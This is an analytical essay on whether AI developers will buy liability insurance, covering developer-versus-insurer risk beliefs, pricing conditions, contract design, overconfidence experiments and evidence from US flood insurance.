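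A high estimate of extinction risk is weak evidence of demand for liability insurance, because nobody would be left to sue. A policy also typically lasts one year, and *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low. A developer's managers could therefore share Hubinger's fears about the next decade and still find next year's premium too high.

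No insurer seems to have published a probability of human extinction, and insurers have no reason to do so. They do discuss whether they could pay for a disaster that society survives. Trout and colleagues think that biological attacks, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI would require special arrangements, such as a mutual insurer for developers or a government backstop. An insurer could agree even if it considered such an event very unlikely, because a single one might bankrupt it.

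### What regulators have done

Most of the evidence about regulators' views on AI risk comes from their actions. CSIS reports that state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. These approvals are weak evidence of how likely the commissioners think such losses are. The commissioners' main duties are to keep insurers solvent and protect customers, and an exclusion helps an insurer stay solvent whether or not the loss is likely. NAIC's 2023 bulletin on AI doesn't show their expectations either, because it concerns insurers' own use of AI.

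National governments have sent mixed signals. The United States has generally favoured light regulation, but in June 2026 it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension suggests real concern about how the models could be misused, but it does not indicate how much an American court might make Anthropic pay. Many governments support the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

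### Who is more pessimistic about which harm

The table compares insurers with people who build or study AI. The last column is a judgement from indirect evidence.

| Harm | People who build or study AI | Insurers | More pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday errors and defamation | Most think AI's benefits match or outweigh its risks; little on defamation | Some report losses and seek exclusions, but many Lloyd's underwriters think clients manage AI risk adequately | Probably insurers |
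| Copyright | Use of data without consent is a leading concern | No probabilities | Unclear |
| Harm to users | No probabilities | Concern about the growth in lawsuits | Perhaps insurers |
| Cyberattacks | Experts expect losses to at least double by 2031 | Cyber events with AI are the most feared combination | Neither, clearly |
| Catastrophe | Typical estimates of a few percent, with some developers' staff far higher | Doubts about whether they could pay, but no probabilities | Some developers' staff |

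The first row is less reliable than it looks because most of the researchers in it are academics. They may be either more or less worried about everyday errors than the managers who decide whether a developer buys insurance.

### Are founders selected for overconfidence?

Trout argues that developers are likely to be optimistic even about catastrophe. Researchers have found that entrepreneurs are unusually optimistic, overconfident and willing to take risks. Venture capital funds reinforce this by favouring founders who pursue very rapid growth, because the funds depend on a few enormous successes. In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize, which is called the winner's curse. Trout suggests that competition between AI companies works similarly, and that the company that builds the most powerful agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates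 their danger.

The last step holds even if developers are right on average. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 10%, and five companies estimate it at 4%, 7%, 10%, 13% and 16%. If each will build only when its estimate is below 5%, only the company that estimates 4% will build, and its estimate is less than half the true risk. The company would soon correct its estimate if accidents were frequent, but a rare catastrophe may come too late for that.

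Trout thinks insurers are better placed than AI developers to judge AI risk, because they have long experience with catastrophes and lose money when they underestimate the risk. Overconfident companies tend to buy too little insurance, so Trout argues that it will probably have to be mandatory.

The argument applies less well to Google, Microsoft and Meta, which are no longer start-ups and whose managers are not chosen by venture capitalists. The research on entrepreneurs is also about founders in general, and a founder who overestimates the chance of getting rich may not underestimate the chance of harming other people.

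Amodei and Musk are also founders, and they estimate a much higher chance of catastrophe than the median researcher does. They could believe these estimates and still choose to build. For example, a founder who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% if a rival leads the field and at 20% if their own company does would expect building to reduce the risk. TechSpot (2026) reports that Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, described this kind of reasoning at Anthropic. According to Coxon, staff there understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, while many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes.

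Such a founder may still show control optimism, a form of overconfidence. An overconfident founder would expect their own company to be more careful than its rivals, and the rivals may well believe the same of themselves. This version of Trout's argument is stronger because it is consistent with the founders' own alarming statements.

Insurers can also suffer from the winner's curse. When several compete for a customer, the one that most underestimates the risk can offer the lowest price. Trout accepts that the lack of accident data is a serious problem for insurers too, and cites critics who found insurers underpricing risk to win market share. Selection may make the leading developer more optimistic than its competitors, but that alone does not make it more optimistic than the insurer that covers it.

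### What people say and what they would bet

People who speak publicly about AI risk often have something to gain. Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. Hubinger's post came weeks before a planned sale of Anthropic's shares that could have valued the company at $2 trillion. But Coxon said executives tone down their fears for the press and are franker in private.

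Legal advice can also give developers reasons both to disclose risks and to avoid describing them precisely. A company selling shares has to warn investors of serious risks, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) made fun of the lawyers who would have to word a warning about this one. In a lawsuit, a developer's earlier statement that a particular harm was likely could help the victim prove that the developer foresaw it. The safest course for lawyers is therefore to list many dangers without giving probabilities.

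Lobbying positions change with the political situation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for federal licensing of AI in 2023, then told it in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). He may have been equally worried about catastrophe both times and changed only his view of licensing, so neither statement is a good measure of how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

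Insurers have reason to overstate the risk in public as well as when negotiating premiums, because companies that sell or broker AI insurance benefit when customers are afraid. Much of the insurance evidence comes from such companies, including Gallagher's survey, Testudo's count of lawsuits and Trout's two papers.

Actions that involve a sacrifice are more convincing than statements. Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic on resigning, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), and so had less to gain from publicity. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to another Fortune article (2026). Signing was a smaller sacrifice than resigning, but a slowdown could reduce the value of the signatories' own shares. Both actions suggest that the fear is sincere, but they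 do not show whether it corresponds to a probability of 2% or 20%.

An ordinary bet on extinction would not reveal it either, because anyone who bet on extinction and won could never collect. The sceptic would have to pay first and get the money back with a bonus if humanity survives. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% should be willing to take $100 now and repay up to $111 at the end, ignoring interest. That bonus is about 1% a year, small enough that ordinary differences in how much people want cash today could easily hide it.

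When courts and companies would survive a loss, an insurer's price for covering it is closer to a bet, because the insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. Suppose an insurer charges $26 million to cover a $1 billion judgment for a year. If that price includes a loading of 30% on top of expected claims, it implies a 2% probability of the judgment. If the insurer instead added 160% because it was unsure of its estimate, the same price would imply 1%. The developer sees only the $26 million, so it cannot tell how much of the price reflects disagreement about the risk and how much reflects the insurer's uncertainty.

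## When disagreement prevents a sale

A developer and an insurer can agree on a premium only if the lowest premium the insurer will accept is no higher than the most the developer will pay. Each sets its limit using its own estimate of the probability of a loss, so if the insurer's estimate is far enough above the developer's, no premium is acceptable to both.

Let *L* be the size of the loss, *p*₁ the developer's probability and *p*₂ the insurer's. The insurer needs its expected loss plus a loading *λ*, so it asks at least (1 + *λ*) × *p*₂ × *L*. The developer will pay its own expected loss plus something extra to be rid of the risk. If this extra, the *risk markup*, is a share *m* of its expected loss, the developer pays at most (1 + *m*) × *p*₁ × *L*. The size of the loss cancels out, and a sale is possible only if

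*p*₂ / *p*₁ ≤ (1 + *m*) / (1 + *λ*).

For the same $1 billion loss, with a loading of 30% and a markup of 50%, an insurer that puts the probability at 2% asks at least $26 million. A developer that puts it at 0.5% offers at most $7.5 million. The insurer's estimate is four times the developer's, but the condition allows a ratio of only about 1.15. Lower administrative costs would not make a sale possible, because the insurer would still ask $20 million with no loading at all. The developer would have to raise its estimate to about 1.73% before the two could trade.

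Now suppose the developer is the pessimist and puts the probability at 3%. It would pay up to $45 million, so it buys. If several insurers share the 2% estimate, competition should push the price down towards $26 million. That is less than the developer's expected loss of $30 million, so it would buy even if it did not mind risk.

A developer with a low best estimate of the probability of a loss may still be willing to pay a high premium if it is unsure of that estimate. In one standard model of ambiguity aversion, a buyer considers a range of probabilities and judges each choice by the one that makes that choice look worst. A developer that thinks the probability could be anywhere from 0.2% to 3% would value the policy as if it were 3%. *Optimal Insurance under Maxmin Expected Utility* (Birghila, Boonen and Ghossoub, 2020) finds in numerical examples that such a buyer pays more for insurance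 as the range widens.

A developer that refuses full cover might still buy some. Suppose it is worth $1.67 billion, so the $1 billion loss would take 60% of its wealth, and an extra dollar matters twice as much to it when it has half the wealth. If it put the probability of the loss at 1.5%, it would turn down full cover at $26 million but would do best to buy about $287 million of cover for $7.5 million. The first dollars of cover are worth the most, and it would buy them as long as the insurer's probability was no more than about 1.9 times its own. If it put the probability at 0.5%, it would buy no cover.

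The markup shrinks as the company grows. A developer with the same attitude to risk and $500 billion of wealth would pay a markup of only about 0.1% to avoid a $1 billion loss. It would buy only if it thought the loss was at least 1.3 times as likely as the insurer did, such as 2.6% when the insurer's estimate was 2%. A company that size could agree with the insurer completely and still have no reason to buy, unless a client's contract required cover or it wanted the insurer's help with claims.

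### Companies that cannot pay

A much smaller company can also refuse cover without being optimistic about its risk. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, imagines someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Full cover would protect this person from losing $30,000, but seven tenths of the premium would go toward harm they could not have paid for anyway.

The start-up with $200 million in assets is in the same position. Even at the insurer's 2% estimate, its expected loss is only $4 million. With a 50% markup, it values cover at $6 million, but the insurer asks $26 million. An observer who saw only the refusal could not tell this start-up from the rich developer that estimates the risk at 0.5% and offers $7.5 million.

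A smaller policy does not help much. If the start-up bought $200 million of cover for a seemingly affordable $5.2 million, a $1 billion judgment would still leave it $800 million to pay, and it would go bankrupt as it would have without the policy. Its owners keep something after the loss only if they buy more than $800 million of cover, which costs at least $20.8 million.

This is why Shavell finds that a risk-averse company of this kind buys either full cover or none when insurers charge only the expected loss. It buys full cover if its assets are above a critical level, which depends on how much it dislikes risk. For example, if an extra dollar matters twice as much to a company with a quarter of the wealth, a company facing a 2% chance of a $1 billion loss buys only if it has more than about $505 million. The level is higher if the insurer can't see how careful its customers are, because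 it then sells only partial cover, which is worth less to them. A company that is indifferent to risk never insures a loss larger than its assets.

The same limit on what a company can lose also makes dangerous activities too attractive. In another of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in harm, because it considers only the $100 million it could lose. The utility may also spend too little on safety.

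A developer's decisions about insuring smaller losses can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the start-up and the insurer both put the chance of a $50 million loss at 2%. The insurer asks $1.3 million for cover, and the start-up, which could pay such a loss itself, buys because it is willing to pay up to $1.5 million. A developer that puts the chance at 0.5% would pay only $375,000, so it doesn't buy. A company that insures losses it could afford but refuses cover for ruinous ones is therefore probably judgment-proof, while one that refuses both is more likely to be optimistic or indifferent to risk.

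A lack of assets cannot explain why Alphabet or Microsoft would refuse a $1 billion policy, because their assets would fall short only if the harm exceeded hundreds of billions of dollars. If a developer with $500 billion sees a 0.1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm, it expects to lose $500 million, a quarter of the $2 billion total expected harm. Insurance would not cover such a loss anyway, since Trout estimates that no company can assemble more than about $20 billion of coverage. Developers whose value lies mostly in future profits are harder to classify. They may have little cash, but they could sell shares to pay a judgment, so their investors probably have far more to lose than the accounts show.

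### Contracts that can survive disagreement

Parties who disagree about only some losses can insure the others. Suppose the developer also faces a possible loss of $100 million, and both parties put its probability at 10%. They still disagree about the probability of the $1 billion loss, with estimates of 0.5% and 2%. The table uses the same loading and markup for every policy, although a real company would probably pay a higher markup to insure against a ruinous loss than a modest one.

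| Policy | Insurer asks at least | Developer pays at most | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses in full | $39.0 million | $22.5 million | No |
| Both losses, with a $100 million deductible | $23.4 million | $6.75 million | No |
| Both losses, with a $200 million limit | $18.2 million | $16.5 million | No |
| Both losses, with a $100 million limit | $15.6 million | $15.75 million | Barely |
| Only the $100 million loss | $13.0 million | $15.0 million | Yes |

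Cover stops at $100 million because the developer and insurer disagree more about the larger loss. The first $100 million of cover pays out after either loss. The developer puts the chance of that at 10.5% and the insurer at 12%, which is 1.14 times as high and just close enough for a sale. Cover above $100 million pays out only after the larger loss, and the insurer's estimate of that chance is four times the developer's, too high for a sale. An insurer that thinks large losses are much more likely than its customer does may therefore sell only a policy with a low limit.

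Kenneth Arrow showed in 1963 that when a risk-averse buyer and a risk-neutral insurer share the same beliefs, the best contract has a deductible with full cover above it. Chi (2018), in *On the Optimality of a Straight Deductible under Belief Heterogeneity*, shows that when their beliefs differ, this holds for every risk-averse buyer only if the insurer is more optimistic about how large a loss will be once one has occurred. More exactly, whatever size a loss has already reached, the insurer must think it at least as likely as the buyer does that the loss will stop there. The insurer in the table does not meet this condition. If a loss occurs, it puts the chance of the larger loss at 1 in 6, while the developer puts it at only 1 in 21.

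A buyer that is more optimistic than the insurer about large losses may share them with the insurer through *coinsurance*, in which the insurer pays only part of each extra dollar of loss. *Insurance Supervision under Climate Change* (2025) cites a 2013 result by Christian Gollier that a buyer's optimism can explain coinsurance above the deductible. Ghossoub, in *Arrow's Theorem of the Deductible with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, finds that the best contract has a deductible that varies with the ratio between the two parties' probabilities for each outcome. The buyer keeps more of the losses that the insurer considers much more likely than the buyer does, because the buyer thinks the insurer charges too much to cover them.

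An insurer that thinks an event is impossible has no reason to charge for covering it. In *Budget-constrained optimal insurance with belief heterogeneity*, Ghossoub finds that the buyer then takes full cover for that event. Insurers that sold general liability policies before they had thought about AI may have similarly covered AI risks for free.

An insurer that does worry about an event can exclude it, but the exclusion should name a cause, such as a cyberattack, rather than a size of loss. If a policy paid for a $100 million loss and nothing for a $1 billion loss, the developer would have a reason to under-report a large loss. Birghila and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a "no-sabotage" condition, under which neither the insurer's payment nor the buyer's uninsured loss may fall as the total loss grows. A limit satisfies this condition, since the insurer's payment stops rising but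 never falls, but it does not remove the disputed loss altogether. Excluding a cause does, though it only works if the parties can tell afterwards what caused the harm.

A higher deductible helps when the parties disagree about smaller losses. Suppose they agree that the $1 billion loss has a 2% chance, but the developer gives the $100 million loss a 2% chance and the insurer gives it 10%. For full cover, the insurer asks $39 million and the developer offers $33 million. With a $100 million deductible, the insurer asks $23.4 million and the developer offers $27 million, so they can trade.

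Insurers also disagree with one another, which can help the buyer. Suppose one insurer estimates an 8% chance of the $100 million loss and a 3% chance of the $1 billion loss, while another estimates 12% and 0.6%. For full cover, the first asks $49.4 million and the second $23.4 million, but the developer in the table will pay at most $22.5 million. If the first insurer instead covers losses up to $100 million and the second covers the rest, they ask only $21.3 million together. *Optimal reinsurance with multiple reinsurers* (Boonen and Ghossoub, 2021) finds that an insurer facing reinsurers with different beliefs also does best to buy in layers. *On the existence of a representative reinsurer under heterogeneous beliefs* (Boonen and Ghossoub, 2019) shows that the insurer can decide how much risk to pass on in total as if it faced a single reinsurer. However, buying in layers exposes each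 layer to the winner's curse.

The developer may also doubt that the insurer could pay. If it accepts the 2% estimate but thinks the insurer has a 20% chance of failing after a $1 billion loss, it values the policy at $24 million instead of $30 million, and the $26 million price is too high. Cummins and Mahul, in *Optimal insurance with divergent beliefs about total default risk*, find that a buyer who is more pessimistic than the insurer about such a failure should buy a policy that covers only part of each extra dollar of loss above the deductible.

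The parties could instead adjust the premium at the end of the year. Refunding part of it if there was no loss does little, because both think a year without a loss is very likely. The refund would have to exceed $1.2 billion to close the gap between the developer's maximum of $7.5 million and the insurer's minimum of $26 million. A surcharge works better if it depends on something more common than the loss. For example, the developer may see a 10% chance that its model causes more than an agreed number of serious incidents, while the insurer sees a 60% chance. The developer pays $1 million at the start and another $42 million if the model exceeds that number. The insurer expects to collect $26.2 million, enough to sell. The developer expects to pay $5.2 million, or $7.3 million if it counts each dollar of the uncertain surcharge as $1.50, so it buys. The surcharge is in effect a bet between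 the two, which adds to the developer's risk and gives it a reason to hide incidents.

A developer can avoid the disagreement by using a captive, an insurer it owns, and setting the premium from its own estimate. But a captive that collects $5 million a year would take 200 years to build up $1 billion, ignoring interest, so the developer still keeps most of the risk, as some large developers do.

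Suppose instead that ten developers, each facing the $1 billion loss, form a mutual and agree that each has a 0.5% probability of that loss. Each member's share of the expected losses is $5 million, so all would join if running costs were modest. If the outside insurer's estimate of 2% turns out to be right, they will pay four times as much on average, but they will pay after the losses happen and need not accept the insurer's estimate beforehand.

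The mutual fails if each developer thinks only its own models are safe. A member that estimates its own risk at 0.5% and each rival's at 2% expects to pay $18.5 million a year for cover it values at $7.5 million, so it would rather stay out. The members could set different shares, but then they would have to agree on who is safest. Pooling also gives no protection if all ten models share a flaw and fail together, since each developer would then pay $1 billion, the same as its own loss.

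### Do overconfident people buy less insurance?

The sale condition assumes that people who underestimate a risk will refuse insurance at a fair price. Economists have tested this in laboratories, where they can measure what people believe and control what they stand to lose, and have found conflicting results.

*The effect of overconfidence on insurance demand* (Bregu, 2022) provides the clearest support. Subjects answered ten trivia questions and stated how likely they thought each possible score was. They then risked losing all their earnings except a $5 participation fee, and could insure as much of the money at risk as they liked. In one decision, the chance of loss equalled the share of questions they had answered wrongly, a share they did not know. In two others, they were told the probability. Someone who answered four questions wrongly but thinks they missed only two will think a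 fair price of 40 cents per dollar of cover is twice what the cover is worth.

In Bregu's doctoral dissertation, *Three Essays on the Effect of Overconfidence on Economic Decision Making* (2017), overconfident subjects bought significantly less actuarially fair insurance when the risk depended on their own unknown score than when they knew the probability. A taste for gambling cannot easily explain this difference, since the same people made both kinds of decision, and overconfidence had no significant correlation with attitudes to risk.

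*Optimism, overconfidence, and insurance decisions* (Coats and Bajtelsmit, 2021) reports a different result from an experiment with 60 business students. Each earned $60 by passing a 20-question driving quiz, then risked losing $45 of it. A computer first drew a ball, with a 10% or 32% chance that the draw would cause the loss. If it didn't, the computer picked a quiz question, and a wrong answer also caused the loss. In some rounds the answer was the student's own, and in others it was another student's. Full insurance cost $14.50. Before deciding on insurance, the students estimated their own score and the average score of the others.

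The students overestimated their own scores by 9% on average and the others' by 2%. The study counts a student as underinsured if they declined insurance that would have raised their expected payoff. Students who overestimated the others' scores were more likely to be underinsured, and each extra 10 percentage points of overestimation multiplied the odds by about 1.65. Overestimating one's own score had no significant effect overall, but that estimate is imprecise and compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 45% rise in the odds for each extra 10 points. There was weak evidence that overconfidence mattered more when the loss depended on the student's own answers. About 56% bought insurance in those rounds, compared with about 68% when the loss depended on someone else's answers.

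Some students paid for precautions instead of insurance, but these reduced only the chance of drawing a bad ball. When that chance started at 10%, a student who had answered 70% of the questions correctly faced an expected loss of about $16.70 without insurance. Spending $7.50 to halve that chance raised the total expected cost to $22.60, well above the price of insurance. Precautions were a poor substitute for insurance when most of the risk came from another source.

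Guber, Kocher and Winter (2020), in *Does having insurance change individuals' self-confidence?*, found no evidence that overconfidence affects the choice to insure. Their 167 subjects in Munich forecast the price of a fictitious stock from two clues and lost points for errors. Insurance cost 22.5 points and covered 65% of the losses, and 109 subjects wanted it. After forecasting, the subjects guessed how they ranked against the others in their session.

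That ranking is a poor measure of how much a subject expected to lose, which is the belief that should matter. The insurance was worth buying for anyone who expected to lose more than about 35 points, and a subject could expect to beat everyone else and still lose 50. The experiment also had few overconfident people to study, since only 38% of the subjects overestimated their rank. The experiments by Bregu and by Coats and Bajtelsmit are closer to a developer's decision because they measured beliefs that bore directly on the chance of loss. But their students risked at most a day's pocket money, and a company's managers would have brokers and lawyers to question their estimates.

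Guber and colleagues also found that having insurance can change how confident people are. In 30% of cases, a random draw gave subjects the opposite of what they had chosen, so the researchers could compare people who had made the same choice but got different results. Uninsured subjects underestimated their rank, while insured subjects judged theirs about correctly. If the same happens outside the laboratory, a survey that asks homeowners about their risk after they have bought or declined cover may partly measure how insurance affected their beliefs.

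## Flood insurance and owners who expect no flood

Flood insurance provides a test of the same idea outside the laboratory. Ordinary home insurance in the United States excludes floods, so owners who want flood cover must buy it separately, almost always from the National Flood Insurance Program, which Congress created in 1968. The government sets the prices. Owners with a federally backed mortgage must buy cover if their house is in a high-risk zone, where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year, but lenders seldom enforce this rule.

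Most owners have no flood insurance. *InsurAgent* (2025) cites a Congressional Budget Office report which found that the National Flood Insurance Program covered 18% of properties in high-risk zones and 4% of those outside. Uptake seems to be higher on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. Wagner (2021), in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, matched houses to policies there and found that just under 60% of high-risk owners had cover between 2001 and 2017.

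### What owners believe

*Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks* (Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, 2015) reports a phone survey of more than 1,000 homeowners in New York City's floodplains. The interviewer asked whether the owner's home would flood more or less often than once in 100 years, narrowed the range with a second question, and then asked for a best estimate. Owners also estimated the cost of repairs. The paper compares these answers with a model based on 549 simulated storms and counts an answer as correct if it was within 50% of the model's figure.

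| Owner's estimate | Too low | Correct | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Damage if a flood occurs | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Expected damage (probability × damage) | 35% | 18% | 48% |

Most of these owners were pessimistic about the probability of a flood, but the interviews took place six months after Hurricane Sandy. The storm had damaged the homes of about 70% of the respondents, and 62% said it had made them think the risk was higher. Only 20% of households in the area that Sandy flooded had insurance when it struck. The survey doesn't show what the uninsured households believed when they decided not to buy, so optimism may still explain their decision.

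*Why Don't More People Buy Flood Insurance*, by Andrew Royal and Margaret Walls in Resources, reports early results from 236 homeowners in the floodplains of Anne Arundel County, Maryland. About 60% were optimistic, putting their yearly chance of a flood below 1%, the official minimum for the zone. The median estimate was 2% among owners who had experienced a flood and 0.5% among those who had not.

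Official maps can be wrong, so an owner who gives a low estimate of flood risk is not necessarily biased. Royal and Walls added a test that doesn't depend on the maps. They asked owners how likely it was that their home was safer than at least half of the other homes in the county's high-risk zone. Unbiased answers should average 50%, but these averaged 59%, and one owner in five was certain. The test could exaggerate the bias if owners of safer homes were more willing to respond. The finished study, *Flood Risk Perceptions and Insurance Choice* (2018), also found that owners' beliefs about their risk predicted whether they bought insurance voluntarily.

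Bakkensen and Barrage (2017), in *Flood Risk Belief Heterogeneity and Coastal Home Price Dynamics*, interviewed 187 people door to door in Rhode Island, about half of whom lived within 400 feet of the water. They asked how likely each person's home was to flood at least once in the next ten years. Coastal residents' average estimate was 21%, compared with 37% from flood models of their homes. If the risk is the same every year, these are about 2.3% and 4.5% a year. Between 60% and 70% of coastal residents gave a lower estimate than the model. This is baseline optimism, since the question was about the home as it stood.

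The survey also suggests that optimists are more likely to end up in dangerous places. On a ten-point scale of worry about coastal flooding, residents of official flood zones averaged 3.7 and everyone else averaged 5.6, although inland residents had to imagine owning a house by the water. People who fear floods tend to live elsewhere, and coastal residents who were very worried were more likely to plan to sell. Trout suspects a similar selection among AI developers. The evidence from Rhode Island is mixed, however, because residents inside and outside the flood zones gave nearly the same ten-year probability, 24% and 27%. Bakkensen and Barrage estimated that coastal homes there cost 13% more than they would if buyers judged the risk correctly, a figure that became 6% to 13% in the published version, *Going Underwater?*

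### How owners respond to price

In the high-risk zones Wagner studied, the average premium was only about two thirds of expected claims. An owner who accepted the programme's estimate of the flood risk should therefore have bought cover, even if they were not risk-averse.

Suppose a flood would cost an owner $60,000, about the average claim in Wagner's data, and has a 2% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $1,200 a year, and the subsidised premium is $800. An owner willing to pay up to 50% more than their own expected loss would buy insurance if they put the chance of a flood above about 0.9%. The median estimate was 2% among Maryland owners who had experienced a flood and 0.5% among those who had not, so an owner with the first estimate would pay up to $1,800, while an owner with the second would pay only $450 and would refuse the policy.

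Wagner measured what owners would pay for flood insurance by using reforms from 2012 and 2014 that raised premiums only for older houses, built before minimum elevation rules. Wagner compared these houses with newer ones in the same area that experienced similar floods. Each $1 increase in the yearly price of $1,000 of cover reduced the share of owners with insurance by 2.7 percentage points. Wagner estimates that only about half of high-risk owners would pay as much as their own expected claims.

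Wagner's figures imply an average premium of roughly $4 per $1,000 of cover. If owners responded in the same way at every price, giving the policies away would raise uptake by only about 11 percentage points, leaving many owners uninsured. This extrapolates far beyond the prices Wagner observed, but it suggests that optimism is not the whole explanation, because owners who thought a flood unlikely but possible would still accept free insurance.

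The uninsured owners might know that their houses are unusually safe. If so, a price increase would drive away the owners who were cheapest to insure, and average claims among the remaining customers would rise. Wagner found no such rise among houses of similar elevation, although hurricane losses vary too much for a precise estimate. Owners did respond to safety they could see. Those whose houses had to meet the elevation rules were about 25% less likely to insure at the same price, and their claims cost 31% less.

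Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021), who also studied lower-risk areas, did find adverse selection. They attribute it to the programme not using all the available information about risk. Fathom, the flood-modelling company that worked with them, reports in *Voluntary purchases and adverse selection in the market for flood insurance* (2021) that voluntary buyers are concentrated where its model differs from the official maps. Some owners therefore seem to know about dangers that the maps don't show.

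The premiums may also not have been the bargain they appear to be. Without Hurricane Katrina, average claims would have been about equal to the average premium. Excluding the storm also removes about 45% of the gap between what cover costs and what owners will pay. An owner who considers Katrina a freak event can reasonably disagree with an insurer that expects another storm like it, and 17 years of claims are not enough to show which of them is right.

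The programme has since introduced Risk Rating 2.0, which bases premiums on each property's risk. Environmental Defense Fund's *Study Finds FEMA's New Flood Insurance Pricing Is Improving Risk Signals* (2025) describes research showing that premium increases substantially reduced uptake, especially in lower-income communities. A higher premium could also persuade owners that their house is in danger and make them want more cover, but any such effect was too small to offset the higher price.

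Beliefs also seem to affect who drops flood insurance when premiums rise. In *Climate Risk Perceptions and Demand for Flood Insurance*, Ratnadiwakara and Venugopal (2020) used 49 million policy records and found that people who deny climate change were less likely to renew voluntary cover after a premium increase. They measured opinions with county-level survey data, so they could not observe what each policyholder believed.

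Whether higher prices harm owners depends on why they refuse cover. Wagner calculates that charging high-risk owners their full expected claims would produce a gain of about $30 per owner a year if their choices reflect what insurance is worth to them. If they refuse because they misjudge the risk, the same change would produce a loss of about $1,770.

### After a flood or a new map

Demand for flood insurance rises after a flood and then fades. The economist Justin Gallagher studied 643 flood disasters across the United States in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2013). In communities that flooded, the number of policies per person rose by as much as 9%, and after nine years the increase was no longer detectable. Price cannot explain this pattern, because the federal flood insurance programme does not raise an owner's premium after a flood.

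One more flood should not change beliefs this much where good records exist. Suppose a town had two floods in 50 years, a rate of 4% a year. A third flood the next year would raise the rate to 5.9%, and after nine more years without a flood it would still be 5%. Someone who considers only the last ten years would see the rate jump from zero to 10% and eventually return to zero. Gallagher found that uptake fits this short memory better than it fits full use of the record. People may forget, or new residents may not know about earlier floods. Uptake did fall faster in communities with growing populations.

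Uptake also rose in unflooded communities that shared local television stations with flooded ones. The increase was about a third as large and lasted six years. It was no greater when the two communities had similar flood histories, which suggests that the news drew people's attention to floods more than it informed them about their own risk. A rule that people who receive federal disaster aid must keep flood insurance may explain part of the rise in flooded communities, but it can't explain the rise where people only saw the flood on television.

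Official flood maps affect both the price of insurance and what owners believe about their risk. If a new map moves a house into a high-risk zone, the owner has more reason to want cover but must pay more for it, so Mulder (2021), in *Mismeasuring Risk*, argues that uptake could rise or fall. Mulder studied high-risk homes that outdated elevation data and models had wrongly classified as low-risk. Their owners underestimated the risk, spent less on protecting their homes and bought less insurance, even though it was much cheaper for them. The mortgage rule, which applies only in high-risk zones, may explain some of this, but it would not explain why the owners underestimated the risk.

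Flood maps often contain errors. *Flood Risk Mapping and the Distributional Impacts of Climate Information* (Weill, 2023) found that maps updated after Katrina wrongly left five million properties out of high-risk zones, and that the updates reduced insurance uptake. The maps had much less influence on the New Yorkers surveyed by Botzen and colleagues. About 46% of owners in the high-risk zone expected to be flooded more than once in 100 years, as did 49% of those in the zone with the lowest official risk. Their experience of Hurricane Sandy probably influenced them more than the maps did.

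### Aid, budgets, attention and trust

Some owners, though probably not most, also refuse insurance because they expect the government to pay for the damage. Federal grants to uninsured households have averaged about $4,500, with a maximum of $33,000. Wagner calculates that they would have to average $54,000 to explain why so many owners refuse cover. Owners who overestimate aid could still be relying on it, and *Willingness To Pay for Flood Insurance* (2020) observes that aid is often more limited or slower than people think. But the flood-zone residents whom Bakkensen and Barrage interviewed expected aid to cover only about 11% of their damage, close to what people receive.

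The response to the new prices shows that tight budgets matter more for poorer owners. They are a weaker explanation for high-risk zones as a whole, where incomes are generally above average and premiums are only about 1% of median household income. Many owners also find the money for insurance after a flood, when their finances are often worse. Most owners are not judgment-proof in the way a small company can be. In the areas Wagner studied, about 45% own their homes outright and would bear the whole loss.

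Inattention is harder to distinguish from optimism. In New York, 28% of owners said the probability of a flood was too low to worry about, and this answer had no significant relation to their modeled risk. Someone who ignores a risk may never have estimated it, in which case they don't disagree with the insurer in the way a developer with a considered estimate of 0.5% does. The effect of television news and owners' weak response to price both suggest that inattention is common.

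Little direct evidence exists on whether owners doubt that claims will be paid. Flood-zone residents in Rhode Island expected insurance to cover only about half of their damage, but this average includes people who had no policy. Distrust of the programme would often be mistaken, since losses stayed within the policy's limit in 93% of the claims Wagner examined. Owners who see their neighbours receive payments after a flood may become more trusting, which could also help explain the rise in demand.

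### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

The flood studies, especially the Maryland finding that beliefs predict voluntary purchases, support the view that optimism keeps people uninsured. They are much less useful for predicting how many AI developers will buy cover. Wagner's estimates average over hundreds of thousands of houses, whereas the AI market has a few large developers, so one chief executive's beliefs could noticeably change total demand.

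Inattention should matter less for AI developers, because they have lawyers, risk managers and brokers to point out risks they could insure. But expert advice may not remove optimism. Risk & Insurance's *Homeowners Underestimate Flood Risk Despite Growing Awareness, Survey Finds* (2026) describes the insurer Chubb's survey of wealthy property owners, businesses and insurance agents. Most respondents agreed that flooding had become worse, yet 62% of the property owners without flood cover said their own risk was low. Most of these owners could probably afford both the premium and good advice. Some of them may be right about their risk, however, and Chubb has an interest in the finding because it sells insurance.

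A developer that has never paid a large judgment is like a homeowner who has never had a flood. If developers react as homeowners do, a large judgment against one would increase demand for cover among its rivals for a few years. Flood premiums barely change after a disaster, but private insurers would probably raise the price of AI cover after such a judgment, so fewer rivals would buy it than if prices stayed the same.

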